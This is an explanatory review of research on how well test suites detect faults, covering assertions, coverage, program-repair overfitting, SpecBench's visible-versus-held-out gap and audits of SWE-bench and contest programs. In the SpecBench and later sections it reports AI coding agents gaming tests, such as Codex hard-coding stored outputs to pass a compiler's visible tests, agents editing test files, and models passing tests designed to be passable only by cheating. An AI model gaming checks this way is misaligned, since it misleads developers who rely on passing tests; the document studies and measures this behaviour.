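Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026), in *Covered Is Not Checked*, measured how much of a test suite's ability to detect faults comes from checking results rather than just running code. They took the developers' tests for eleven open-source Java systems and disabled the assertions, which are the statements that compare a result with what the developer expected, at random and in steps until none remained active. A disabled assertion still ran, but the test ignored its outcome, so the tests ran the same code at every step and coverage stayed the same.

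In all eleven systems, the tests detected a smaller share of the planted faults without assertions than with them. In commons-cli, a library for command-line programs, the share fell from 90.6% with all assertions active to 48.6% with none. In commons-codec, a library that encodes data, it fell from 89.4% to 26.9%. Even without assertions, the suites detected between 10% and 60% of the faults, mainly because some faults made the program crash.

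Rahman and colleagues also looked for code that the developers' original test suites ran but did not check. For each branch outcome that the tests covered, they used a tool to force the program to take the opposite branch, then reran the tests that reached it. For 18.2% of the 32,944 covered outcomes, the program took a different path and every affected test still passed. A third of the methods with complete branch coverage contained at least one such outcome. (A method is a function that belongs to a larger unit of code.) In commons-cli, for example, the tests covered all eight branch outcomes of a method that produces a text description of an option. The tool could reverse seven of them without making any test fail, because the tests checked only that the description existed and began correctly.

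Weak assertions explain only some of these cases. The researchers examined 22 of them in detail:

| Explanation | Cases |
|---|---|
| Detecting the change would need a different input | 11 |
| The change affected the program's internal state but no result that mattered | 8 |
| The change produced a visible difference that no test checked | 2 |
| The measuring tool caused the result | 1 |

The undetected outcomes still help locate weak testing. Rahman and colleagues planted other kinds of fault throughout the code. In every system, these faults were 12 to 55 percentage points more likely to survive in code controlled by an undetected outcome than in code controlled by a detected one. The researchers claim only an association, since weakly checked code may differ from the rest in other ways.

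Missing inputs were also the more common problem in a small experiment by Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*. They tested code that keeps a chat window up to date with an AI agent's messages. Their original suite of eleven checks passed a correct version and failed a version with many defects, which is the usual evidence that such a suite works. But when they removed only the code that discards duplicate events, all eleven checks still passed, because a second safeguard rejected the duplicates in every test.

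Xu and Tao added a check for this fault and then froze the suite. A reader who had not seen the test inputs proposed ten new faults, and the suite detected five. Of the five it missed, three never had any effect during the tests. One of these made the program ignore capitalization when comparing session names, but no test used two names that differed only in capitalization. No assertion could have detected these three faults with the existing inputs. The other two corrupted the program's internal records without changing anything the checks examined.

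The researchers then added five new inputs, reusing the existing types of check, and the suite detected all five missed faults. They had chosen the inputs after studying those faults, so this does not show how well the improved suite would detect new ones. The reader had also looked for faults that the suite might miss, so the original suite's detection of five out of ten faults is not an estimate of how many ordinary faults it would detect.

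### Expected behaviour that no test checks

Even a suite that checks everything the code does may miss some of what the code is supposed to do. *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores* (Paul and Holmes, 2026) gives an example from a Java library. The documentation for one method says that it returns an empty array, and the same one every time. The only test covers the whole method but checks only that the array is empty. If a developer changed the method to create a new array on each call, the test would still pass, but programs that relied on getting the same array could fail.

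Paul and Holmes built a tool to find such gaps in ten well-tested Java libraries. For each of 8,922 documented methods, the tool used a language model to list what a developer could expect the method to do, based on its documentation and code. It then recorded which tests called the method and used the model to judge which expected behaviours each test checked. The tool extracted 20,729 behaviours and flagged 5,083, about 25%, as untested.

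The model made mistakes, so the researchers corrected this figure in three steps:

1. A second language model reviewed the 5,083 flagged behaviours. It agreed that 4,722 were untested and judged that tests already checked the other 361.
2. Two of the researchers examined 50 behaviours from each group. They confirmed 38 of the 50 in the "untested" group as genuine gaps, and found 5 genuine gaps among the 50 in the other group.
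3. Applying these rates to the full groups gives 4,722 × 0.76 + 361 × 0.10, or about 3,625 genuine gaps.

By this estimate, 71.3% of the flagged gaps were real, and 17.5% of all the expected behaviours were untested. The 71.3% has a standard error of 5.6 points, so sampling error alone could put the untested share anywhere from about 15% to 20%. Paul and Holmes call 17.5% a lower bound because the model may have counted some behaviours as tested when no test checked them. Their correction covers only the flagged behaviours, so it does not measure how often this happened among the 15,646 that the tool counted as tested. The extraction step was more accurate, with an estimated 93.1% of the listed behaviours valid.

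The share of behaviours left untested ranged from 6.6% in commons-cli to 29.3% in the charting library JFreeChart. These behaviours commonly involved errors that a method should report or the handling of empty inputs. Of the methods with 100% line coverage, 38.2% had at least one untested behaviour, as did 29.6% of those with a perfect mutation score. Five of the untested behaviours led the researchers to real inconsistencies, which the projects then fixed. An untested behaviour is not necessarily a defect, though, and many of those found would do little harm if they broke.

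Tool-generated suites designed to reach high coverage also had gaps. Paul and Holmes examined tests from two generators, EvoSuite and ASTER, for four of the libraries. Most of the methods had more than 90% line coverage, but EvoSuite's tests missed an estimated 20.6% of expected behaviours and ASTER's missed an estimated 27.1%. These estimates are less certain because they reuse the 71.3% correction from the developers' own suites. Neither generator uses the documentation, which may explain why they miss behaviours it describes.

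Paul and Holmes also cite a 2015 experiment by Gay and colleagues, *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, as evidence that optimising a suite for coverage can make it worse at detecting faults. Another experiment, by Wei and colleagues, shows why coverage is a poor signal for when to stop testing. Gopinath and colleagues report that its random tests of 14 program modules soon stopped reaching new branches but kept finding new faults. In contrast, the suites that Andrews and colleagues built for coverage did better than random ones. But they selected these from a comprehensive pool of existing tests, so the tests may already have had good checks.

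### How low coverage limits detection in AI agents

An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools, such as a tool that cancels a booking. Developers often change an agent's instructions or tools and then run a suite of tasks to see whether the agent has become worse. Coverage here means the share of tasks in the suite that involve a given rule or tool.

In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) planted seven defects in a simulated airline service agent. He tested each one with 50 hand-written tasks from a public benchmark and with 90 scenarios that a model generated from the airline's policy and the agent's tools. A suite detected a defect if its pass rate fell by more than 10 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval for the fall excluded zero. The hand-written suite detected none of the defects, and the generated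 suite detected one, an instruction to transfer every customer to a human.

Low coverage explains many of the misses. A defect can lower the pass rate only by causing failures in scenarios that it affects and that the agent passed before. If there are b such scenarios in a suite of N, the defect can lower the pass rate by at most

```
b / N
```

Yadav calls this limit the ceiling, and developers can calculate it before a defect exists. In the generated suite, 12 of the 90 scenarios involved the cancellation tool, and the original agent passed 8 of them. Removing the tool could therefore lower the pass rate by at most 8/90, or 8.9 points. That is below the 10-point threshold, so removing the tool could not by itself cause a drop large enough to count as a detection. The table shows the five defects for which Yadav could identify the affected scenarios.

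| Defect | Generated scenarios involving it, out of 90 | Ceiling, in points | Fall in pass rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour cancellation rule deleted | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| "Cannot" changed to "can" in one rule | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Cancellation tool removed | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| Every customer transferred to a human | 9 | 10 | 14 (detected) |
| Policy cut to its first 40% | 51 | 49 | 2 |

On the hand-written suite, the agent passed 27 tasks without the cancellation tool, up from 25 with it. The original agent had passed three of the tasks that required the tool, and without it the agent failed all three, but it happened to do better on other tasks. Developers who looked only at the pass rate would have seen a small improvement and missed the loss of the tool.

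They could avoid this by scoring the affected tasks separately. The pass rate fell by 67 points on the 12 generated scenarios that involved the cancellation tool. Yadav chose this analysis after seeing the main results, but developers who have just changed a tool would know which tasks to examine. Varied scenarios also helped. A suite of 30 routine scenarios detected none of the defects. When suites of the same size also included unusual and difficult requests, 5 of 20 random selections detected the transfer defect.

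A high ceiling does not guarantee detection. Cutting the policy to its first 40% could have lowered the pass rate by 49 points but lowered it by only 2. The ceiling can also be too low if the labels miss some affected scenarios. The instruction to transfer every customer disrupted conversations unrelated to transfers, so the pass rate could fall by more than the ceiling.

The experiment was small, with one example of each defect and most conversations run only once. When Yadav repeated the seven hand-written tasks that involved the cancellation tool three times each, the original agent passed only 3 of 21 attempts, all on the same task, so at least two of its three original passes were partly luck. The same model also played the agent, the customer and the judge, so all three could share blind spots. With a threshold of 15 points, neither airline suite would have detected anything. One detection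 out of seven is therefore not a reliable estimate of how well such suites work, but the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any suite that developers score by its average.

### Where coverage helps

Coverage is most useful for finding what a suite leaves out. Before any conversation ran in Yadav's experiment, coverage showed that no generated scenario tested the 24-hour cancellation rule. In conventional software, a coverage report lists the lines that no test runs.

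Ahmed and colleagues tested whether poorly tested statements later need more bug fixes. They measured the coverage and mutation score of each statement in 49 Java projects as of 1 December 2014, then counted the bug fixes that developers later made to it. They stopped counting once a statement was changed for any other reason, since the old tests might no longer apply. Uncovered statements received an average of 1.20 bug fixes, compared with 0.68 for covered ones.

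Finer differences were much less informative. The correlation between a statement's mutation score and its later bug fixes was only about −0.12. A threshold worked better. Code with a mutation score of at least 75% needed about half as many fixes as code below that level. This may help a team decide where to add tests, but it gives little reason to prefer a suite that scores a few points higher.

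These figures come from observation, so coverage may not cause the difference. Code that is hard to test may also be easier to get wrong. The program that classified the changes recognised only 43% of bug fixes, though this would distort the comparison only if it missed more of them in one group.

Covered statements still needed more than half as many fixes as uncovered ones. A tester planning intensive final testing can therefore use a coverage report to decide where to look first, but has no reason to skip covered code.

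## Experiments on programs written to pass visible tests

The experiments on coverage measured how well a suite detects faults that arose, or that researchers planted, without regard to the tests. But for many programs, a person or an AI model runs the tests and revises the code until everything passes. Passing is then much weaker evidence that the program is correct. Developers now give whole projects to coding agents (AI models that write, run and correct code by themselves) and often review little of the result.

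### How selection weakens a test suite

The process repeats three steps:

1. Change the code.
2. Run the visible tests.
3. Keep the change if more tests pass, and otherwise discard it.

A change that breaks something the tests don't cover passes the third step as easily as a harmless one. If a wrong change that passes the tests is easier to find than the right one, the process will usually find the wrong one first.

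Suppose a tool tries 10,000 changes to a faulty program. One change repairs the fault. Nine others make the failing test pass without repairing anything, for example by switching off the feature the test uses. The tests reject the other 9,990, but if the tool picks at random from the changes that pass, it has only a 1 in 10 chance of picking the real repair.

The rule of three fails for the same reason. It is valid only if each test is a fresh chance for the program to fail, but a process that continues until every test passes always ends with no failures on those tests, whatever the failure rate on other inputs. Passing the visible tests then shows only that the program handles those cases.

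### Patches that passed the tests they were given

Researchers first measured this effect in automated program repair. A repair tool takes a faulty program and a test suite with at least one failing test, tries many small changes, and accepts any patch that makes the whole suite pass. One well-known tool, GenProg, deletes statements or copies them from elsewhere in the program, then recombines the changes that pass the most tests. Its developers reported repairing 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs.

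In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined all 414 reported GenProg patches. Only 110 gave the right output on every test. GenProg had accepted most of the others because some test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error. Of the 110, just 5 were correct, and they repaired 2 of the 105 bugs.

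Of the 110 patches, 104 only removed functionality. Typically, one test triggered a fault in a feature that no other test used, so disabling the feature made the suite pass. For example, the image library libtiff had a faulty check against numbers too large for their format. GenProg's patches deleted the check, which reopened a security hole that let an attacker run code remotely. To test how far deletion alone could go, Qi and colleagues built a tool that could only remove functionality. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 bugs and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

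They suggest that a weak test suite may be adequate for human developers, who understand the program and want it to work, but not for an automatic search. On this view, how much confidence passing the tests justifies depends on how the code was produced as well as on the tests.

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured overfitting with a second set of tests. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs from a beginners' programming course. Each program had two independent test suites, one written by the instructor from the requirements and one generated by a tool to cover every branch of a model solution. GenProg and a second repair tool used the instructor's tests to produce patches, which the researchers then checked against the generated tests. The median patch from each tool passed all the instructor's tests but only 75% of the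 generated ones. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were more likely to break generated tests than to fix them.

One program had to return the middle of three numbers. In this case GenProg used the six generated tests, and the program failed the one with input 2, 0, 1, for which the correct output was 1. GenProg's patch returned the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. No other generated test had a second number smaller than the first, so the patched program passed all six. But given 6, 2, 8, it returned 8 instead of 6. The original program had passed six of the instructor's seven tests, and the patched one passed only five.

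The students who wrote these programs also overfitted. Although they saw only how many of the instructor's tests their code passed, and never the tests themselves, their final versions often failed the generated tests. Smith and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the students' fixes and the tools'. Both experiments are limited because the student programs were tiny and GenProg is crude by current standards. Motwani, Soto and colleagues later studied the same problem in real Java programs in *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) reports that it also affects recent repair systems, including one from Google.

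Language models' patches also overfit, even though the models can read the bug report and reason about what the code should do. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 449 real problems from Python projects. For each problem, a model wrote a patch and a test based on the bug report, and the researchers then ran hidden tests from the project's developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first patch passed the model's own test on 229 problems, but 50 of those patches (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0%) failed.

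When the first patch failed its visible test, the model could revise the patch, the test or both, up to 15 times. This produced 22 new passes for Claude, 14 of which failed the hidden tests. Selection probably explains part of this much higher failure rate, but the problems may also have been harder, since the first patch had failed on all of them. The IBM team also did not separate bad patches from bad tests. If the model wrote a test that required the wrong behaviour, only a wrong patch could pass it.

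### How SpecBench measures the gap

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of experiment to whole programs written from scratch. They work at Weco AI, a company that develops coding agents. They count 30 tasks in their benchmark, although the full list contains 31. The tasks range from a parser for a simple data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

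For each task, an agent receives a written specification, some starter code and a visible test suite, which it can run as often as it likes. Most visible tests exercise a single feature. The held-out tests combine the same features, as real use would, and the agent never sees them. A task has on average 59 visible tests and 93 held-out ones. The measure of interest is

```
Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate
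```

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the reward hacking gap. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without achieving the goal it is meant to measure. The researchers argue that a program that meets the specification should have no gap, because the held-out tests are meant to add no requirements and the reference solution for each task passes both suites.

One task is to build a database that answers queries in the language SQL. The visible tests separately check four operations: `SELECT` chooses what to show, `JOIN` combines tables, `GROUP BY` sorts rows into groups, and `HAVING` keeps only groups that meet a condition. A held-out test might use all four to list the departments with more than five employees:

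```
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees
JOIN departments ON employees.dept_id = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 5
```

The agents often wrote a separate piece of code for each operation, with no shared record of which columns existed. Each piece worked alone. In a combined query, the grouping code could not find the department's name, because that column had come from a table that the joining code added. One such database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 points. (This task has only 11 held-out tests, so a single test is worth about nine points.)

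### Results across agents and program sizes

Zhao and colleagues made about 2,000 runs with OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source tool that they paired with several other models. They also used three search methods, which choose the version of the program that the agent should develop next. One of these methods, AIDE, came from a team that included three of SpecBench's four authors.

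All the models scored close to 100% on the visible tests, so these scores could not be used to tell strong models from weak ones. Scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code, for example, scored roughly 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones with every search method.

The gap tended to be larger on larger tasks. On tasks with a reference solution under 10,000 lines, the worst gap was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no held-out test. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution (28 in the paper's abstract). Size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

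Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, tended to have smaller gaps, but even the strongest had gaps. The models date from late 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

Some programs improved with more search steps, but the worst gaps persisted and often grew. In an earlier experiment by the same team, agents tried to speed up pieces of code for graphics processors. The visible measure was the speed of the piece alone, and the hidden one was the speed of training a whole model with it. Between step 10 and step 100, the difference between the success rates on the two measures grew from 26 to 58 percentage points.

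The most extreme program came from a task to write a C compiler, which translates source code into instructions that a machine can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a table 2,900 lines long. Its "compiler" recognised each test program and produced the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE selects by visible score, so it chose the table over the real compiler.

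### Whether the gap measures cheating

A program can also have a large gap because it is unfinished, even if nobody tried to cheat. Suppose every feature works alone, and any two features work together 90% of the time. A test that combines four features involves six pairs, so if the faults are independent, it passes with probability 0.9^6, or about 53%. If the visible tests check only single features, the visible score would be 100% and the gap about 47 points. A gap of zero doesn't show that a program works, since a program that fails every test also has one.

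Much of the evidence from SpecBench fits both explanations. Larger programs have more connections between features, so honest mistakes would also produce larger gaps in them. Weaker models may have larger gaps simply because they are worse at designing programs whose parts work together.

Reading the code can separate the two. Nobody trying to write a compiler would store the answers to the test programs, so the table is clear evidence of gaming. When Zhao and colleagues inspected the generated programs, however, they found that such deliberate exploits were rare. Failures to combine features were much more common, and the researchers accept that the agent was not deliberately reward hacking in the SQL case. Their own cases show how little the size of a gap reveals about its cause:

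| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap, in points | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 | Does not compile anything |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% | 65 | Features do not work together |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 | Accepts invalid programs |
| Genuine compiler that AIDE rejected | 53% | 43% | 10 | Unfinished |

Another experiment tested whether agents failed because the visible tests gave them no reason to combine features. The researchers added visible tests that combined features and left the held-out suite unchanged. On the SQL task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could do the work once the tests rewarded it. On the C compiler task, the gap rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. The researchers conclude that some combinations were too difficult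 for the agents. The SQL result is good evidence that the agents overfit by building what the visible tests rewarded, but they could do this without intending to deceive.

Claude's C Compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, is a weaker case for the researchers' interpretation. Its developers had worked with a large public collection of C programs, not with SpecBench's visible tests. Almost all of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice, which it did because the public collection contained only valid ones. Zhao and colleagues present this as reward hacking, but an ordinary blind spot would look the same. The comparison also favors the compiler, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the public collection its developers had used. If it passed all 150, as seems likely from its record, it passed only about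 66% of the tests that were new to it.

No independent replication of SpecBench appears to have been published, but other researchers have found more direct ways to detect gaming. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents easy opportunities to cheat, such as editing the test files or writing the expected answers into the code. A language model that judged the agents' work was highly effective at recognising clear cases, and held-out tests improved detection only minimally. *Truthgate* (2026) describes another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, whose tests can be passed only by cheating, and frontier models often pass them.

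A third method is to disable the part that the user asked for. *Building to the Test* (Vaughan, 2026) describes, second-hand, a study in which agents had to build a software library and a demonstration of it. In 12 cases, the researchers replaced everything in the library with code that did nothing, and the test scores did not change because the demonstration contained its own copy of the features. In three comparison cases where the demonstration used the library, the scores collapsed. One agent passed all 222 tests without delivering a library.

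For a release decision, the failures may matter more than the cause of the gap. A database that cannot answer combined queries is unfit for use whether or not the agent cheated. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because better tests may help an agent that lacked guidance but not one that lacks the ability.

### Keeping held-out tests informative

Held-out tests can lose their value in the same way as visible ones. An agent that can read a test, or was trained on it, can store the answer as Codex did, so the tests need to be secret. But keeping the individual tests secret is not enough, because an AI model may still detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

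Testers also have to limit how often they reuse a held-out suite, since even a score reveals information about it. The students overfitted even when they knew only how many tests they had passed. The IBM team hid the visible test from the model and told it only whether its patch had passed. Of the patches that passed after revision, 8 of 14 from Claude and 11 of 16 from GPT-4o still failed the hidden evaluation. These samples are small, but they provide no evidence that withholding the test solves the problem.

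Choosing the best of many candidates by their held-out scores also makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose a team scores 100 candidate programs on 100 held-out tests, and each program would pass 70% of all possible tests. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If they are independent, the best score will typically be about 81%. On a fresh set of tests, the winner would score around 70%.

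Once developers repair a program in response to a held-out test, that test has become a visible one. Qi and colleagues corrected GenProg's faulty test scripts, wrote new tests to expose its wrong patches and ran the tool again. It produced 13 new patches that passed every test, including the new ones, but all 13 were wrong. After the researchers added two more tests to expose these patches, GenProg found none at all. A team can move used tests into its standard suite to catch the same failure if it recurs, but it needs new tests to evaluate the next version. Intensive final testing also gradually becomes a visible suite if testers repeat the same campaign before every release and developers fix whatever it finds.

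Finally, the tests must require nothing beyond the specification. If the specification for the averaging function does not define the average of an empty list, a held-out test that expects 0 would unfairly fail a program that reports an error. A reference solution that passes both suites, as in SpecBench, proves that the tests can be passed, but they may still be unfair because the solution may rely on the same unstated assumption as the tests. A stricter check is to have someone who has seen only the specification write a second solution, then examine every held-out test it fails.

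New tests can follow the specification and still differ greatly from the visible ones, and they should, since near-copies add little evidence. Testers don't always need an exact expected answer for each new test. Yang and colleagues generated extra inputs and checked only for crashes and memory errors. This rejected 321 of 427 overfitted patches from GenProg and similar tools. The other 106 were wrong in ways those checks did not detect.

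## Audits of programs already marked as correct

Planted faults and generated programs show what can get past a test suite. To find out how often faults get past one in real work, researchers take programs that an accepted suite has passed, test them harder, and count how many are wrong. The count usually misses some faults, because the new tests are incomplete too. It can also include correct programs if the new tests demand something the task never required, so somebody has to check whether each changed verdict is justified. Such an audit finds only wrongly passed programs. To find correct programs that a suite wrongly failed, researchers have to examine the tests or the rejected programs.

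### How SWE-bench marks a fix as solved

Much of this work concerns SWE-bench, a benchmark for AI coding agents with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task begins with an issue, which is a user's report of a bug or request for a change, that the project's developers have since resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and it writes a patch. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests:

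- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests passed before the change and should still pass after it.

A patch that passes both groups of tests counts as a solution. The agent never sees the tests for the fix, so it can't tailor its patch to them the way repair tools and SpecBench's agents did. But the developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, which serves as the reference, and had little reason to anticipate mistakes in other patches.

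OpenAI later hired 93 developers to remove tasks with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. The remaining 500 tasks form SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies came to use as a standard measure of coding ability.

### Tests that the benchmark left out

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) audited 877 patches from three leading AI tools, all marked as solved by SWE-bench Verified. The paper found that the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed for the original fix. A patch can therefore break something that another test file checks and still be marked as solved.

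When the researchers ran all the developers' available tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed at least one test that the reference fix passed. They ignored failures that concerned only coding conventions, such as stray spaces, and repeated the tests to discard unstable ones. Excluding the faulty patches lowered the average resolution rate (the share of the 500 tasks solved) by 4.5 percentage points, from about 58% to 54%.

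One of these patches changed how the web framework Django encodes session data, apparently in a way that Django's existing decoding function could not read. The developers had a test for the decoding function, but the benchmark did not run it. Running existing tests would have been enough to find this fault, without more intensive testing.

### Comparing each patch with the developers' fix

Wang and colleagues then looked for wrong patches that the developers' tests could not expose. They built PatchDiff, a tool that searches for a test on which a patch and the reference fix behave differently. It works in four steps:

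1. Run the developers' tests and record which functions they call on the way to the changed code.
2. Give a language model one of these functions, both patches and the surrounding code, and ask for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other.
3. If a test fails with both patches, have the model repair it until it passes with the reference fix.
4. Run each remaining test 20 times with each patch. Keep it only if it always passes with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

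PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and 215 of these had passed all the developers' tests. For example, the mathematics library SymPy does not allow points with imaginary coordinates. When a user switched off automatic evaluation, the check for this also rejected ordinary points such as (1, 2). One AI tool's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error and passed the tests but also let SymPy accept imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff produced a test that tried to create such a point, and only the reference fix rejected it.

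Two correct fixes can also behave differently if the issue leaves a detail open. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. Half of the wrong patches resolved the issue but broke something else, and another 6 only partly resolved it. Running all the developers' tests had exposed only 11 of the 22 wrong patches.

The researchers could not decide whether the other 51 patches were correct. One patch addressed an issue in which saving a figure in the charting library Matplotlib caused an error because part of the figure, the canvas, could not be saved. The AI tool's patch left the canvas out, so the reloaded figure had none, while the reference fix kept it available. The issue does not specify whether the canvas should be available after reloading, so more tests can't settle a case like this.

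If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 patches are wrong. Adding 23 faulty patches that only the developers' tests had exposed gives 97, or about 11% of the 877. Wang and colleagues calculate that these errors inflate the resolution rates by 6.4 points on average (6.2 in their abstract). Their margin of error for the sample would put the share of wrong patches between about 8% and 14%. The undecided patches add more uncertainty, since the share would be about 31% if all of them were wrong.

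### Writing stronger tests

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and for SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 relatively self-contained tasks. When a patch and the reference fix gave different results, two of the researchers reviewed the case. They found 36 tasks with insufficient tests.

In one task, the charting library Seaborn had to fit a curve to lists of x and y values with some data missing. One AI patch removed the gaps from each list separately and reported an error if the lists then had different lengths. It passed the original test, which had gaps in both lists, but failed a new test with missing data only in x. Removing the gaps left fewer x values than y values, so the patch reported an error instead of fitting the curve.

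UTBoost's total of 345 wrongly passed patches includes some whose failures the original tests had detected but the benchmark had not recorded. SWE-bench uses a program called a parser to read test results from a log. When a test's name and result were on different lines, the parser could mistake part of the description for the name and miss the real test. The new tests exposed 262 of the 345 patches and a repaired parser exposed 143, with some overlap, so only the repaired parser exposed the other 83.

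Yu also worked on a larger audit, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which collected the 11,041 patches that the top 30 agents had used to pass tasks in SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. A language model first wrote tests for each issue, then added tests to run any uncovered lines that affected the fix or depended on it. Next, it wrote plausible but wrong versions of the reference fix that passed all the original tests, and added tests to reject any that also passed the new ones. This is mutation testing with more realistic faults than a changed constant or a deleted call.

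The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 of the patches (19.78%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. The first tests the model wrote rejected at least one patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. As in the experiments on coverage, running more code helped less than checking for particular mistakes. Adding coverage raised the number of tasks to 198, while adding tests against the wrong versions raised it to 251.

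In one task, Django starts the command-line program of the database PostgreSQL and has to pass it a password through an environment variable, a named setting that can hold only text. The two versions differ in one place:

```
env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd         # 25 of the AI patches
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)    # reference fix
```

The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so a patch passes whether or not it converts the password with `str`. If the password in the settings is the number 12345, the reference fix converts it to text, but the AI patches leave it as a number and Python cannot start the program. The original test ran the faulty code, but no text password could trigger the failure. All 25 patches failed a new test that used a non-text password.

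Reviewers could disagree about whether these patches are wrong. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, asks for a new way to start the program and does not mention numeric passwords. Wang and colleagues might have left such a patch undecided. The harm would also be small, since a user could put the password in quotation marks, but the audit counts this fault the same as one that destroys data. None of the audits here ranks faults by severity, so their percentages are not rates of critical failure.

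Two of the SWE-ABS researchers sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error:

| Type of error | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 47 |
| Incomplete fix, such as a missed special case | 35 |
| Wrong type of data | 7 |
| Mishandled limit of a range | 6 |
| Off by one | 1 |
| Other | 4 |

The researchers also checked their new tests for fairness and found that, in 53 of the 500 tasks, the tests required details of the reference fix that a correct patch need not share. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.78% figure. Leaving out the 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejections, or about 15% of the patches. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on the corrections, but the researchers themselves judged whether the tests were fair.

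### Contest programs with exact rules

Programming contests are easier to audit because each problem defines the legal inputs and usually allows only one correct output for each input. The contest site AtCoder judges programs with tests hidden from contestants. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,375 programs that AtCoder had accepted for 106 problems. For each problem, OpenAI's Codex wrote a new test suite from the problem statement and one correct solution. It had no access to the official tests or the programs under audit.

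The researchers took the expected output for each test from eight accepted programs that agreed with one another. A program that gave a different output was only a suspect, and many suspects turned out to be innocent:

| Stage | Programs |
|---|---|
| Failed a new test but no official test | 736 |
| Removed because the failure did not recur reliably | 7 |
| Removed because a larger panel of accepted programs agreed with the suspect | 125 |
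| Removed because the difference was only rounding | 15 |
| Confirmed as wrong | 589 |

All but two of the 125 came from a single problem, where the eight reference programs were wrong and the suspects were right. A separate program, written from the problem statement alone, confirmed that every input used as evidence was legal. The 589 confirmed cases make up 2.9% of the accepted programs and come from 74 of the 106 problems.

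Four other agents brought the total to 906, or 4.4%. Across all five agents, the researchers discarded another 1,094 flagged programs because they had failed only on inputs that the problem statements forbid. Without this check, wrongly flagged programs would have outnumbered those with real faults. Human reviewers examined a sample of 203 confirmed cases and overturned none. The audit covered only the first 200 accepted C++ programs for each problem, so it does not give an error rate for the whole site.

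The new suites were no better than AtCoder's overall. When the researchers reran the official tests on programs that AtCoder had rejected for logic errors or crashes, the tests caught 93.6% of them, while the five agents' suites caught 91.9% to 93.2%. Codex's suites also missed 1,136 programs that the official tests rejected. A second suite can therefore find hundreds of new faults without being stronger than the first, as long as its inputs are different.

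An auditor can also read the accepted program and look for its weak point. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes an AI agent called Arbiter that does this, and gives the example of a program that scored 100 in a USA Computing Olympiad contest. After solving the main problem, the program grouped the cows by strategy and, for each group, ran a loop whose length was the square of the group's size. Arbiter gave all 200,000 cows the same strategy, so the loop had to run 40 billion times and the program exceeded the time limit.

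### Correct programs that the tests reject

A suite can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks (about 82).

In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task was to add type information to the diagrams produced by the code checker Pylint. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name is not in the task description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests required behaviour that was not in the description. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but the developers had fixed three at the same time, and the tests check all three.

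OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, where unfair tests are most likely, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if every other task were sound, about 16% of the 500 tasks would be flawed.

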